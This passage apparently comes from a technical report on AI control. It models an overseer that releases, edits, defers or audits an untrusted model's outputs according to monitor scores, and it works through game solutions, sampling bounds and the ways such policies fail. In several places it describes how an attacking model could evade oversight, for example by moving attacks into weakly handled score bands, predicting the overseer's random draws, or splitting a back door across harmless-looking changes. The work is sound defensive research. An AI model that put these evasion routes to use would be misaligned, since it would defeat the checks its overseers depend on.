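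Testing against a fixed collection of attacks can hide the same mistake. If the collection contains only attacks on payments and reports, the policy from round 3 looks like an exact equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues had to measure their network policies against a fixed collection because nobody can calculate the true equilibrium of those games. Apart from sampling error in the payoffs, their results show which method gets closest to equilibrium within that collection, but an attack outside it could do more harm.

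Tong and colleagues likewise tested their defence against a learned attacker and two simple ones. Results against the simple attackers show that the defence does not depend entirely on one model of the opponent. But these attackers are weaker than the learned one, so testing against them can't show how much the learned attacker missed.

Any known attack sets a lower bound on the worst-case harm, however poor the search method. An overseer can therefore train several attackers with different algorithms and starting points, try every attack that worked against earlier policies, and use the greatest harm that any of them causes as its estimate. Further attacks can only raise that estimate toward the true value. In a small version of the task, the overseer can also calculate the best attack exactly and check whether the learned attackers find it.

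## What a solved game adds to a threshold sweep

An overseer could also choose its thresholds without solving a game, by running a *threshold sweep*, which tries many settings and records safety and usefulness at each. The results depend heavily on whether the overseer tests every setting against one fixed set of attacks or builds a new attack for each setting. The overseer can also measure how much harm attacks do under each response, and use those measurements to solve a game.

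In the three-band example, a released attack does 2 units of harm in the low band, 6 in the medium band and 10 in the high band. If a higher band never gets a weaker response than a lower one, there are ten possible settings:

| Low band | Medium band | High band | Honest work lost | Harm from high-band attacks | Harm from the best attack on that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| release | release | release | 0 | 10 | 10 |
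| release | release | edit | 0.005 | 5 | 6 |
| release | release | defer | 0.020 | 0 | 6 |
| release | edit | edit | 0.020 | 5 | 5 |
| release | edit | defer | 0.035 | 0 | 3 |
| release | defer | defer | 0.080 | 0 | 2 |
| edit | edit | edit | 0.100 | 5 | 5 |
| edit | edit | defer | 0.115 | 0 | 3 |
| edit | defer | defer | 0.160 | 0 | 1 |
| defer | defer | defer | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |

### Sweeping against recorded attacks

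Suppose the overseer collects attacks before it has any defences. The attacker has no reason to hide, so it puts every attack in the high band, where attacks do the most harm. When the overseer replays these attacks against each setting, it sees only the column for high-band attacks. Deferring the high band and releasing everything else appears to stop all harm for a loss of 0.02, so the overseer chooses that setting.

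An attacker who responds to this policy moves to the medium band and does 6 units of harm. The overseer could have held the harm to 6 with a quarter of the loss by editing the high band instead of deferring it. For the same loss of 0.02, it could have edited both the medium and high bands and held the harm to 5, but the sweep wrongly ranks that policy below deferring the high band.

Collecting more attacks in the same way would not help. A thousand more would also fall in the high band, and would only make the overseer more confident that the harm is zero.

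### Rebuilding the attack for each setting

An adaptive sweep avoids this mistake by searching for the most harmful attack on each setting. It gives the overseer the last column of the table, which shows that limiting harm to 3 with fixed thresholds loses 0.035.

Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2018), in *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks*, used this approach to protect traffic lights from an attacker who changes their schedules to cause jams. Each junction has a detector with an adjustable sensitivity. In a traffic simulator, they measured false alarms over a month of normal traffic and detection delays over a day of traffic for each attack. They then searched through combinations of sensitivities on randomly generated road networks, working out a new attack on two junctions for every combination.

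Giving each detector its own sensitivity led to much lower losses than using the best single sensitivity for all of them. It caused slightly more false alarms but far less congestion. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred rounds of the search.

Finding the worst attack exactly is NP-hard in the network model, so a greedy search builds attacks one junction at a time, always adding the junction that increases the damage most. On networks small enough to check every attack, the damage it found came within 5% of the true worst case. An overseer who trains attackers against a language model will rarely be able to make this comparison on the full system.

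### What remains distinctive about solving the game

An adaptive sweep and a solved game both allow for an attacker who responds. The clearest difference is that the usual sweep tries only fixed thresholds, while the solution of a game can be a random mix:

| Limit on harm | Loss with fixed thresholds | Loss with the best random mix |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
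| 2 | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.142 |
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

At the same loss of 0.02 that the overseer accepted after the sweep against recorded attacks, the best mix limits average harm to 3.75. Under this mix, the overseer edits three quarters of both medium and high outputs, releases the remaining medium outputs, and defers the remaining high ones.

Dividing the high band more finely would not let fixed thresholds match the random mix, as long as attacks in every part of the band do 10 units of harm, because the attacker would use whichever part the overseer only edits. Fixed thresholds do have one advantage, though, because they limit the harm from every attack and not just the average. The random mix holds average harm to 3 units, but it lets a high-band attack do 5 units of harm 60% of the time and none otherwise. An overseer for whom 5 units would be disastrous might accept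 the extra loss of 0.009 from fixed thresholds to rule that out.

A sweep can include random mixes of responses, but there are many to test. If the overseer varies the shares in each band in steps of 10%, each band has 66 possible mixes, and three bands together have 287,496. Solving the game requires only the harm from each response in each band, which a linear program uses to find the best mix.

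The solution also comes with a proof that no policy in the model does better, whereas a sweep finds only the best of the settings tried. Suppose the attacker makes 5/8 of its attacks in the medium band and 3/8 in the high band. If the overseer releases everything, the average harm is 5/8 × 6 + 3/8 × 10 = 7.5. The most efficient first step is to edit the high band, which removes 1.875 units of harm for a loss of 0.005. A further loss of 0.015 is just enough to edit the medium band, or to defer the high band instead of editing it, and either removes another 1.875. No policy that loses 0.02 can therefore reduce the average harm from this attacker below 3.75. Since the random mix never allows more than 3.75 on average, it is optimal.

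Shadow prices are harder to get from a sweep than from a solved game. With 200 audits for every 10,000 honest outputs, reviewers can't cover even the high band, which contains 500 of them. A sweep over rules that treat every output in a band alike would therefore show no benefit from those audits. In the solved game with a harm limit of 3, the same audits save the value of 56 honest outputs.

Solving the game also lets the overseer predict results for settings it hasn't tried. Suppose a better editing tool removes 60% of the harm instead of half, for the same loss of value. The overseer has to remeasure the harm from edited attacks but can reuse everything else. The new solution holds harm to 3 for a loss of about 0.021, down from 0.026. With a sweep, the overseer would have to retest every setting that uses editing.

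### What a sweep can reveal

These predictions depend on an accurate payoff model, which a sweep doesn't need. In a sweep, the overseer runs the whole system, lets the attacker do what it can, and adds up the harm. The three-band game assumes that harm depends only on an output's band and the overseer's response. But an attacker might hide half of a back door in each of two harmless-looking changes, which do little damage separately and a great deal together. The game's payoffs leave out this combined harm, while a sweep that measures total harm would include it if the attacker in the experiment finds this strategy.

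A sweep can also expose a false assumption about the defences. In the game, deferring everything reduces harm to zero. If the trusted model copies parts of the untrusted draft, the overseer will see some harm remain at that setting.

Measurement can also settle questions that theory leaves open. Laszka and colleagues used a simulation to test whether an attacker does better with small changes to the traffic lights, which take longer to detect, or with large ones. Larger changes blocked more cars in total before detection, even with the detector set to raise no false alarms over a month. This result could easily have been different with another detector, and nobody could have deduced it from the rules of the game alone.

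### Building a game from simulations

An overseer can combine the two methods by measuring the payoffs in experiments and then solving the resulting game. This is called *empirical game-theoretic analysis*. The analyst chooses some strategies for each player, simulates every combination many times, enters the average payoffs in a table, and solves the game with an ordinary game solver. Researchers have used this method for more than twenty years to study auctions, financial markets and computer security. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys the field.

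In one of the survey's examples, three bidders compete in a series of three auctions. Each bidder offers 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item is worth to them. The full game is too complicated to solve by hand, because a bid can depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds. But with three strategies each and interchangeable bidders, there are only ten combinations. The payoff table built from 10,000 simulations of each combination had one equilibrium in fixed strategies, in which everyone bids 30%.

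*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) applies this method to programs that set prices, running each pair of pricing strategies repeatedly from different starting points. A payoff table leaves out the order of moves and what each player knows at each point, both of which matter in long tasks. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes a version that keeps this information by estimating a game tree instead of a table.

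In the three-band example, the table of harm has 12 cells, one for each of the four responses in each band. To fill a cell, the overseer has an attacker produce harmful outputs that score in that band, applies the response, and averages the harm that remains. Measuring the deferral cells tests whether deferral removes all the harm. The overseer can measure the share of honest work in each band from ordinary logs, without simulating attacks.

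### How payoff errors affect the policy

Averages from a limited number of trials are never exact. Suppose every cell is within e of its true value. The overseer compares policies that lose the same amount of honest work, and picks the one with the lowest estimated worst-case harm. Its choice can then do at most 2e more harm than the best policy would have done:

1. The harm that a policy allows in a band is a weighted average of cells, so the estimate for each band is also within e of the truth. The same is then true of the estimate for the worst band.
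2. The chosen policy's true worst-case harm is therefore at most e above its estimate.
3. That estimate is no higher than the estimate for the truly best policy, or the overseer would have chosen differently.
4. The estimate for the best policy is at most e above its true worst-case harm.

The first step is a special case of a result in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), which shows that a strategy's worst-case payoff changes by no more than the largest payoff error, e. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves that if both players follow an equilibrium of the estimated game, neither could gain more than 2e in the true game by switching strategies.

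Losses close to 2e can happen. Suppose policy A allows 4 units of harm and policy B allows 5.9, but errors of 1 make them look like 5 and 4.9. The overseer chooses B and suffers 1.9 more harm than it had to. Choosing the lowest estimate tends to favour policies whose harm the trials happened to underestimate. A sweep has the same bias, since it also picks the best-looking of several noisy results.

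An overseer who must keep harm below a firm limit can allow for the error by solving the game with the limit lowered by e. If e is 0.2 and the true limit is 3, the overseer solves the game with a limit of 2.8. If the estimates are accurate, this precaution raises the loss of honest work from 0.026 to about 0.030, assuming no audits.

### How many trials are enough

The standard calculation uses *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. If each trial gives a result between 0 and c, the chance that the average of n trials is too high by more than e is at most exp(−2ne²/c²), and the same limit applies to the chance that it is too low by more than e.

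With k cells there are 2k ways to go wrong, because each cell can be too high or too low. To keep the total chance of any such error below δ, the overseer can allow each of them a chance of δ/2k. Solving for the number of trials per cell gives

n = c² × ln(2k/δ) / (2e²).

The table below uses 12 cells (k = 12), harm from 0 to 10 (c = 10) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). Its last column gives the most harm the chosen policy could allow when the best policy with the same loss of honest work allows 3.75.

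| Trials per cell | Trials in total | Largest error, e | Guaranteed limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,400 | 1.24 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 0.56 | 4.9 |
| 7,700 | 92,400 | 0.20 | 4.15 |
| 30,900 | 370,800 | 0.10 | 3.95 |

With 200 trials per cell, the solved policy's guaranteed limit on harm is slightly above the 6 units that the policy based on recorded attacks allowed. The solved policy will probably do much better than that, but 200 trials per cell are too few to prove it.

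Halving the error takes four times as many trials. Adding cells has much less effect on the number of trials needed per cell. Going from 12 cells to 1,200 raises that number by only about 75%, although the total across all cells grows 175-fold.

More trials can also save honest work, because they let the overseer use a smaller safety margin. With 200 trials per cell, an overseer who has to keep harm below 3 must solve for a limit of 1.76, which loses about 0.068 of the value of honest work. With 7,700 trials per cell, the loss falls to about 0.030. The extra trials, about 90,000 in total, therefore save the value of about 380 outputs in every 10,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many outputs the system handles and how much each simulated attack costs to run.

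### Tighter error estimates

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible results, so the number of trials it requires is enough for the most variable results in that range. *Bennett's inequality* also uses the variance, a measure of how much results differ between trials. If no cell has a variance above 1, the formula in Wellman and colleagues requires about 515 trials per cell to keep the error within 0.2, instead of 7,700. If attacks do either no harm or the full 10 units, equally often, the variance is 25 and the formula requires about 7,900 trials, slightly more than Hoeffding's. Attacks on code may well be like this, since a back door usually either works or doesn't.

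*Bootstrapping* estimates the error from the results themselves. The analyst draws random samples from the recorded results, with repeats allowed, builds a new payoff table from each sample, and sees how much the conclusions change. Wellman and colleagues tried this on a small auction game with 20 trials per cell. The formal bound allowed payoff errors of up to about 5.6. In almost all of the 50 resampled tables, the most a player could gain by abandoning the estimated equilibrium was less than 0.72. In the true game, it was 0.01.

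Bootstrapping is much more informative than the formal bound, but Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that it can be too optimistic when results are skewed or include outliers. Rare, serious harm produces such results. Suppose one edited attack in 20 does the full 10 units of harm and the others do none, for an average of 0.5. There is a 36% chance that 20 trials will contain no successful attack. Every resampled table would then show zero harm, and the overseer would see no sign of uncertainty.

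Adjusting for luck can make each trial more informative. In one of the survey's examples, a simulated computer-parts market took seven hours of processor time per run, and profits depended heavily on how many customers happened to turn up. Correcting for customer demand cut the number of runs needed by up to half. An overseer could correct for task difficulty in the same way, so that a response doesn't look safe just because its trials included few good opportunities for harm.

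### Measuring only the cells that matter

When the overseer limits harm to 3, it releases every low-scoring output, and the attacker avoids the low band. Errors in measuring the harm from edited, audited or deferred low-scoring outputs then don't change the solution, so those 3 of the 12 cells need only enough trials to confirm this pattern.

Lanier and colleagues turn this idea into a general method for games whose strategies are complete policies. They prove that a player's possible gain from switching depends only on payoff errors weighted by how often the opponent uses each strategy. Measuring every attack against the policies the overseer actually uses, and every policy against the attacks the attacker uses, is enough to remove the effect of unmeasured cells. With 21 strategies on each side, this means measuring 80 of the 441 cells if each player mixes two strategies, but 360 if each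 mixes twelve.

The method predicts unmeasured payoffs from earlier results, then runs trials on cells whose payoffs are uncertain and likely to affect the equilibrium. It also measures a few cells at random, because policies that the prediction model treats as similar can perform very differently. Measuring every cell took about three times as many simulations. In the game where players mixed two strategies, the most that either player could gain by switching was 2.4% of the payoff range with this method and 3.6% with full measurement, a difference that could be due to chance. In the game where players mixed twelve strategies, full measurement was clearly better, at 4.5% compared with 8.2%.

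In their tests, the standard 2e bound typically overstated the true error 11-fold, while their weighted bound overstated it about twofold. An overseer couldn't calculate the weighted bound in practice because it requires the true payoffs. They also give a guarantee that uses only measured results and assumes the worst about every untested combination, so an overseer would assume that any attack it has not tested against its policy does the full 10 units of harm.

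Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, show that in the hardest games every sampling method needs four times as many trials to halve the error. In some simple games, twice as many trials are enough, but only for finding strategies whose payoff against each other is close to the game's true value. An overseer needs a policy that holds up when the attacker switches to a best response, which is generally harder to find.

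### Testing the solution

After solving the estimated game, the overseer can return to the real system and train new attackers against the chosen policy. Suppose the game predicts harm of 3.75 with an error of at most 0.2, but the new attackers average 5 units of harm over thousands of trials. Sampling error is then very unlikely to explain the gap, and the game more probably contains a wrong assumption. The overseer should find out how the new attacks work before measuring the old cells more precisely. If the new attackers average only 3.75, the result supports the prediction but doesn't prove it, because they may have missed a better attack.

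## What the models leave out

In the three-band example, the policy that holds harm to 3 releases every low-scoring output, edits every medium one, edits 60% of the high ones and defers the other 40%. It is the best policy only if the numbers behind it are right. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) lists four places where a committed strategy can go wrong: the payoff estimates, how the leader carries out the strategy, what attackers observe, and how they behave. Some of these errors only waste honest work, while others let through more harm than the overseer planned for.

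### Wrong estimates of harm

The calculation assumes that a released attack does 2 units of harm in the low band, 6 in the medium band and 10 in the high band. If a medium-band attack does 8 units instead, editing lets through 4 rather than 3. Mistakes in the low band are worse because the policy does nothing there, so if a low-scoring attack does 7 units of harm, all 7 get through.

An overseer's overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out, because the attacker attacks where the overseer was too optimistic. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) proves this for a two-target game. Two sets of estimates with the same mean squared error can give the defender different payoffs, and in both cases the attacker picks the target whose value the defender underestimated. So the average accuracy of the estimates is a poor guide to how well they protect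 the overseer.

The simplest fix is to widen the safety margin that the overseer already keeps for sampling error, though no margin covers a kind of attack that nobody thought to measure. If every harm might be 20% higher than its estimate, lowering the limit from 3 to 3/1.2 = 2.5 is enough, and the loss of honest work rises from 0.026 to 0.035.

### Scores that change their meaning

A score's meaning can also change after the overseer measures it, for instance after an update to the untrusted model or the monitor. If only the honest work changes, the policy wastes more of it but is no less safe. Suppose the medium band grows from 15% to 30% of honest outputs and the low band shrinks to match. The harm limit still holds, because it depends only on what attacks do in each band, but the loss rises from 0.026 to 0.041.

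A change in the harmful outputs is more dangerous. If an attack that does 6 units of harm starts to score low, the overseer releases it, and the worst-case harm doubles from 3 to 6. The logs of honest work would look the same as before.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) offer a partial solution in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. Their auditor checks claims for benefits or loans without knowing in advance the mix of claimants, which changes each round. It keeps a list of candidate audit policies that doesn't depend on the mix and chooses among them at random, giving more weight to those that have done well. Its total shortfall relative to the best fixed policy in hindsight grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, the upper bound on the average shortfall per round is a tenth as large.

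But this auditor knows the value of each claim and penalty, and only the mix of claimants changes. An overseer could use the same method to keep up with changes in honest work, but it would have to build new attacks after every significant update to learn whether low-scoring attacks have become more harmful.

### Edits and replacements that fail

If editing removes 30% of the harm instead of 50%, a medium attack does 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 units of harm. A high attack also does 0.6 × 10 × 0.7 = 4.2, since deferral still stops the other 40%. If editing works as planned but deferral fails one time in ten and lets through the full harm, a high attack does an extra 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.4, for a total of 3.4.

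| | Worst-case harm under the old policy | Loss of honest work needed to return to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as assumed | 3 | 0.026 |
| Editing removes 30% | 4.2 | 0.041 |
| Deferral fails one time in ten | 3.4 | 0.0275 |
| Both | 4.6 | 0.045 |

The error in editing increases harm more than the error in deferral because the policy edits every medium output and most high ones. An overseer who discovers it can bring harm back to the limit of 3 by deferring 29% of medium outputs and 57% of high ones. If the error is in deferral, deferring 50% of high outputs instead of 40% is enough. But unreliable deferral also rules out the safest policies on the frontier. A high attack does 1 unit of harm on average even if the overseer defers everything, so no mix of release, editing and deferral can hold harm below 1.

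The average harm reduction from editing can be misleading. A tool that halves harm on average might stop half of all attacks completely and leave the rest untouched. An attacker who knows which attacks survive will use only those, and the worst-case harm becomes 6 in both the medium and high bands. The overseer should therefore measure editing against attacks designed to survive it. For deferral, a person can review a random sample of the trusted model's replacements, which also helps if the trusted model's alignment is in doubt.

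### Errors that coincide

Adding another check helps less if both checks miss the same attacks. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 4% of attacks get past both. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

For AI reviewers, ρ may be high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Reviewing code is a different task from forecasting, but if the same correlation applied, about 16% of attacks would get past both AI reviewers, and the second would catch less than a fifth of what the first missed. With two human reviewers and a correlation of 0.2, about 7% would get past both.

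Using better models may not make their errors less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong answers and models chose among them at random, the figure would be 33%.

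Aircraft designers also have to plan for backup systems that fail together. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, asks them to consider multiple failures with a common cause, and to prevent one event from damaging more than one redundant channel. An overseer can similarly combine different kinds of checks, such as automated tests, a person and a model from another developer. It should then measure how often these checks miss the same attack, because multiplying their separate miss rates assumes that the misses are independent.

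### What the attacker can reach and what it knows

If the attacker can't produce a harmful change that scores medium, editing the medium band prevents no harm and adds 0.015 to the loss, more than half of the total. An overseer would need good evidence that the attacker can't do this before leaving the band unedited, because 6 units of harm would get through if the assumption were wrong.

Real attackers may also make mistakes. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) compares a defender who plans for an imperfect attacker with one who plans for an exact best response. In 25 versions of one game, the defender who planned for mistakes did 46% to 175% better on average against attackers of varying skill. In a 16-node game, the difference was only about 0.25%.

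In the three-band example, an attacker who chooses badly can only do less harm, but this isn't true of every game. In the small game from Korzhyk and colleagues, choosing *a* and *b* with equal probability leaves the follower indifferent between *c* and *d*. The leader earns 2.5 if the follower picks *d*, but only 0.5 if the follower picks *c*. Choosing *b* 51% of the time makes *d* strictly better for the follower and still earns the leader 2.49.

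Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that this fragility is typical. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the leader's best commitment is almost certainly unique, and if it involves randomizing, the follower almost certainly has another best response that makes the leader worse off. Zero-sum games are not fragile in this way. Neither is the three-band policy if the attacker cares only about harm, because an attack does 3 units of harm in either the medium or the high band. An audit rate meant to deter attacks is fragile, which is another reason to set it slightly above the rate at which the attacker is indifferent.

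The three-band policy stays within its limit even if the attacker knows the probabilities, but not if the attacker can predict individual draws. The attacker would then submit a high-scoring attack only when the overseer is about to edit, and the harm would rise from 3 to 5. The overseer can prevent this by drawing only after each output arrives, using a source of randomness that the untrusted model can't read.

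### A policy that held until an assumption changed

An attacker may have options that the model of the game rules out. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) reports such a case from tests of a system that US defence agencies might use to inspect cybersecurity alerts. About 1,919 alerts arrived each hour, and the regular analysts could inspect at most 1,920. A learned policy decided when to call in extra analysts, who could make 28,800 more inspections over two weeks. The operations centre wanted the average wait for an alert to stay below four hours.

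The policy's designers had trained it against random surges in alerts. The evaluators instead trained an attacker to add alerts at the worst times, and let it see the backlog and how many inspections the defender had left. When the attacker could add no more alerts than the defender had extra inspections, the wait stayed below three hours in all 500 runs and below two hours 97% of the time. With 10% more alerts, the attacker pushed the wait above four hours 22% of the time.

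Shah and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version with a fixed inspection rate, that a simple rule can keep the backlog under control if the attacker has no more resources than the defender, which helps explain the policy's success. But the model restricted the attacker's moves in a way that reflected how the defender's staff worked, and a real attacker would not have to obey that restriction. When the evaluators removed the restriction and trained a new attacker, the wait exceeded four hours 12% of the time.

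They repaired the policy by adding the new attacks to its training. The wait then stayed below two hours 95% of the time, and further searches found no harmful attack, though a learned attacker can miss one. A more thorough search under the original restriction would not have found the successful attack, because the restriction excluded it. An overseer can look for similar gaps by listing every limit its game places on the attacker and checking whether the real system enforces each one.

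### Irreversible harm

Averaging over random choices makes sense when there are many losses and each is small enough to recover from. If 100 attacks do 3 units of harm each on average, the overseer can plan for a total of about 300 units. The average is much less useful when a single successful attack does permanent harm, such as publishing every customer's medical records.

Suppose editing stops half of attacks completely and lets the other half do full harm, and the attacker can't tell which will survive. Under the policy for a limit of 3, a high attack succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. The average harm is still 3, but each attack does either 10 units of harm or none. If the attacker can try ten times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

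The overseer could instead cap the chance that any attack ever succeeds. To keep that chance below 1% over ten attempts, each attempt may succeed with a probability of only about 0.1%. In the high band, this means deferring 99.8% of outputs and editing the rest. Mixing editing with deferral, which saved honest work when the overseer limited average harm, is now almost ruled out wherever an attack could be irreversible. How much honest work this loses depends on how well the score separates such attacks from the rest:

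| Where irreversible attacks can score | Approximate loss of honest work |
|---|---|
| high band only | 0.035 |
| medium and high bands | 0.080 |
| any band | 0.400 |

The cap also requires deferral to be far more reliable than before. If deferral fails one time in ten, even deferring every time cannot bring an attack's chance of success down to 0.1%.

The number of attempts a model gets also matters, and it depends on whether anyone notices the failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the overseer detects a failed attempt with probability d and then withdraws the model. A model that keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability s/(s + (1 − s)d). If s is 1%, this is about 2% when d is 50%, but about 17% when d is 5%. Deferral normally discards an output unread, so d could be close to zero. Auditing a sample of the discarded outputs would raise d.

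Aviation similarly sets stricter limits on how often more severe failures may occur. FAA guidance allows a major failure condition about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one about once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and says that calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely. The numbers don't transfer directly to oversight, because an attacker will seek out rare conditions that an aircraft would meet only by chance. The rule about single failures transfers better, and implies, for example, that one edit should never be the only protection against permanent harm.

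Randomizing doesn't always increase the risk of disaster. When a reviewer has time for only one of two files, choosing at random halves the chance that an attack succeeds. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) compared randomized and fixed plans for disrupting an opponent's network by their average loss in the worst cases. In every problem where randomizing made a difference of more than 1% during planning, it also gave lower losses on new data. *Dice-sion Making under Uncertainty* proves that whether randomizing can help depends on the measure of risk, the available options and whether the decision-maker knows the probabilities. An overseer with too few reviewers may have to randomize, but one that can defer every output that might do permanent harm should not randomize just to save a little honest work.

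A risk-averse measure does not necessarily solve the problem. In Sinha's game, the players dislike uncertainty about their environment but still average over their own random choices. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015) replaces each average in the payoff table with the full distribution of possible damage, so the table still includes rare disasters. A cap on the chance that an attack succeeds is simpler, provided the overseer includes its own random draws when calculating that chance.

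The word "irreversible" also needs a definition. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) distinguishes the loss of flexibility for an uncertain future from harm that is different in kind. A cap suits harm that nothing could make up for, but when the concern is flexibility, the overseer may do better to wait. The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

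Suppose an AI asks to delete an old database. Deleting it does 1 unit of good if the request is honest and 10 units of harm if it isn't, and 5% of such requests are harmful. Approving the request now yields 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 units on average. If a check tomorrow would reveal whether the request is harmful, waiting yields 0.95 units on average, minus any loss from the delay. The information is therefore worth 0.5 units, and the overseer should wait if the loss from the delay is smaller than that.

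### Games without a best policy

Some games have no exact solution, even when the overseer knows every number. Das and colleagues give an example in which half of applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An audit costs the agency 1, and an applicant caught falsely claiming the higher payment pays a penalty of 4. If the agency audits a share p of the higher claims, an applicant who qualifies for the lower payment gets 1 by telling the truth and 2 − 4p on average by lying. The applicant therefore does better by lying when p is below 25% and by telling the truth when p is above 25%.

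The agency's average payoff per applicant is p if everyone claims the higher payment, and (4 − p)/2 if everyone is honest. At exactly 25%, applicants who qualify for the lower payment are indifferent between being honest and claiming the higher one, and Das and colleagues assume they choose whichever is worse for the agency.

| Audit rate | Applicants who qualify for the lower payment | Agency's payoff |
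|---|---|---|
| 24% | lie | 0.24 |
| 25% | lie, in the worst case | 0.25 |
| 26% | tell the truth | 1.87 |
| 30% | tell the truth | 1.85 |

The agency earns almost 1.875 at a rate just above 25%. For any rate above 25%, a slightly lower one does better, but the payoff drops sharply at 25% itself, so no rate is best. This hardly matters in practice, since choosing 26% lowers the payoff by only 0.005. Das and colleagues provide an algorithm that gets as close as the agency likes to the upper limit on its payoff, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of applicant types.

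In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), the lack of an optimum points to a more serious gap in the paper's model. A customer pays a provider for AI-written text but can't see whether the provider used a cheaper AI model. In one example, the better AI model costs the provider 1 more and is worth 2 to the customer, and an inspection that reveals which one was used costs 1. If the customer always inspects and pays 1 for the better AI model, the customer spends 2 and gains nothing overall.

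The customer could instead commit to inspecting half the time and paying 2 when an inspection finds the better model. The provider still earns 1 on average, but inspections cost only 0.5, so the customer keeps 0.5. Inspecting one time in 100 and paying 100 leaves the customer with 0.99. The customer can always do slightly better by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment, so there is no best contract, and the promised payment grows without limit.

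No real customer could keep such a promise. Saig and colleagues prove that an optimum exists again if either the customer can't commit to an inspection rate or the payment after an inspection can't exceed the payment without one. The inspection game has the same weakness with penalties. Its deterrent check rate, g/(g + F), falls toward zero as the penalty F grows, but there is a limit to how heavily an AI model can be penalized. An overseer should therefore set a realistic upper limit on F before trusting a very low check rate.

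A solution may exist but be impractical to compute. Sinha proves that when the players are risk-averse, even approximating one is NP-hard in general. The three-band game avoids this difficulty because it limits average harm, so it can be solved as a linear program.

### Filters that can't be exact

A perfect filter would block every harmful output and release every harmless one, leaving the overseer no trade-off to make. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that no such filter is possible for some policies. For a language model that can produce any finite string of text, a computable exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. If no algorithm can, every computable filter that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

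No algorithm can block every program that would ever perform a harmful action while allowing all the others. Any program that does nothing harmful can be extended with a harmful action that runs only after the original program finishes. The extended program is then harmful exactly when the original finishes. A perfect filter could therefore tell whether any such program will finish or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case.

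Exact filters remain possible in several situations:

- The policy concerns only the form of the text, such as a list of banned phrases.
- Outputs have a maximum length. There are then finitely many of them, so an exact filter exists in principle, though it may be hard to find or slow to run.
- Every program stops within a number of steps that a computer can work out from its text. The filter can run the program and see what it does.
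- The policy forbids specific actions, and a monitor can see every action and stop it before it happens.

The theorem doesn't determine how often a filter makes mistakes in ordinary use, and the rate could be very low. But a low average error gives little protection against an attacker. If an adversary is behind 1% of uses and gets a forbidden output past the filter half the time, and each success does at least 10 units of harm, the expected harm is at least 0.01 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.05 per use, however rarely the filter makes mistakes on ordinary outputs.

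The three-band game doesn't require an exact filter, so the theorem doesn't undermine it. For some irreversible harms, the overseer can also avoid the problem by controlling actions instead of judging code. For example, it can't always tell from a program's text whether the program will delete the backups, but it can prevent this by requiring every deletion to pass through a monitor that can refuse it. The monitor doesn't need to block any program that leaves the backups alone. But it has to cover every way a program could reach the backups, and it doesn't protect against harms that nobody specified in advance.
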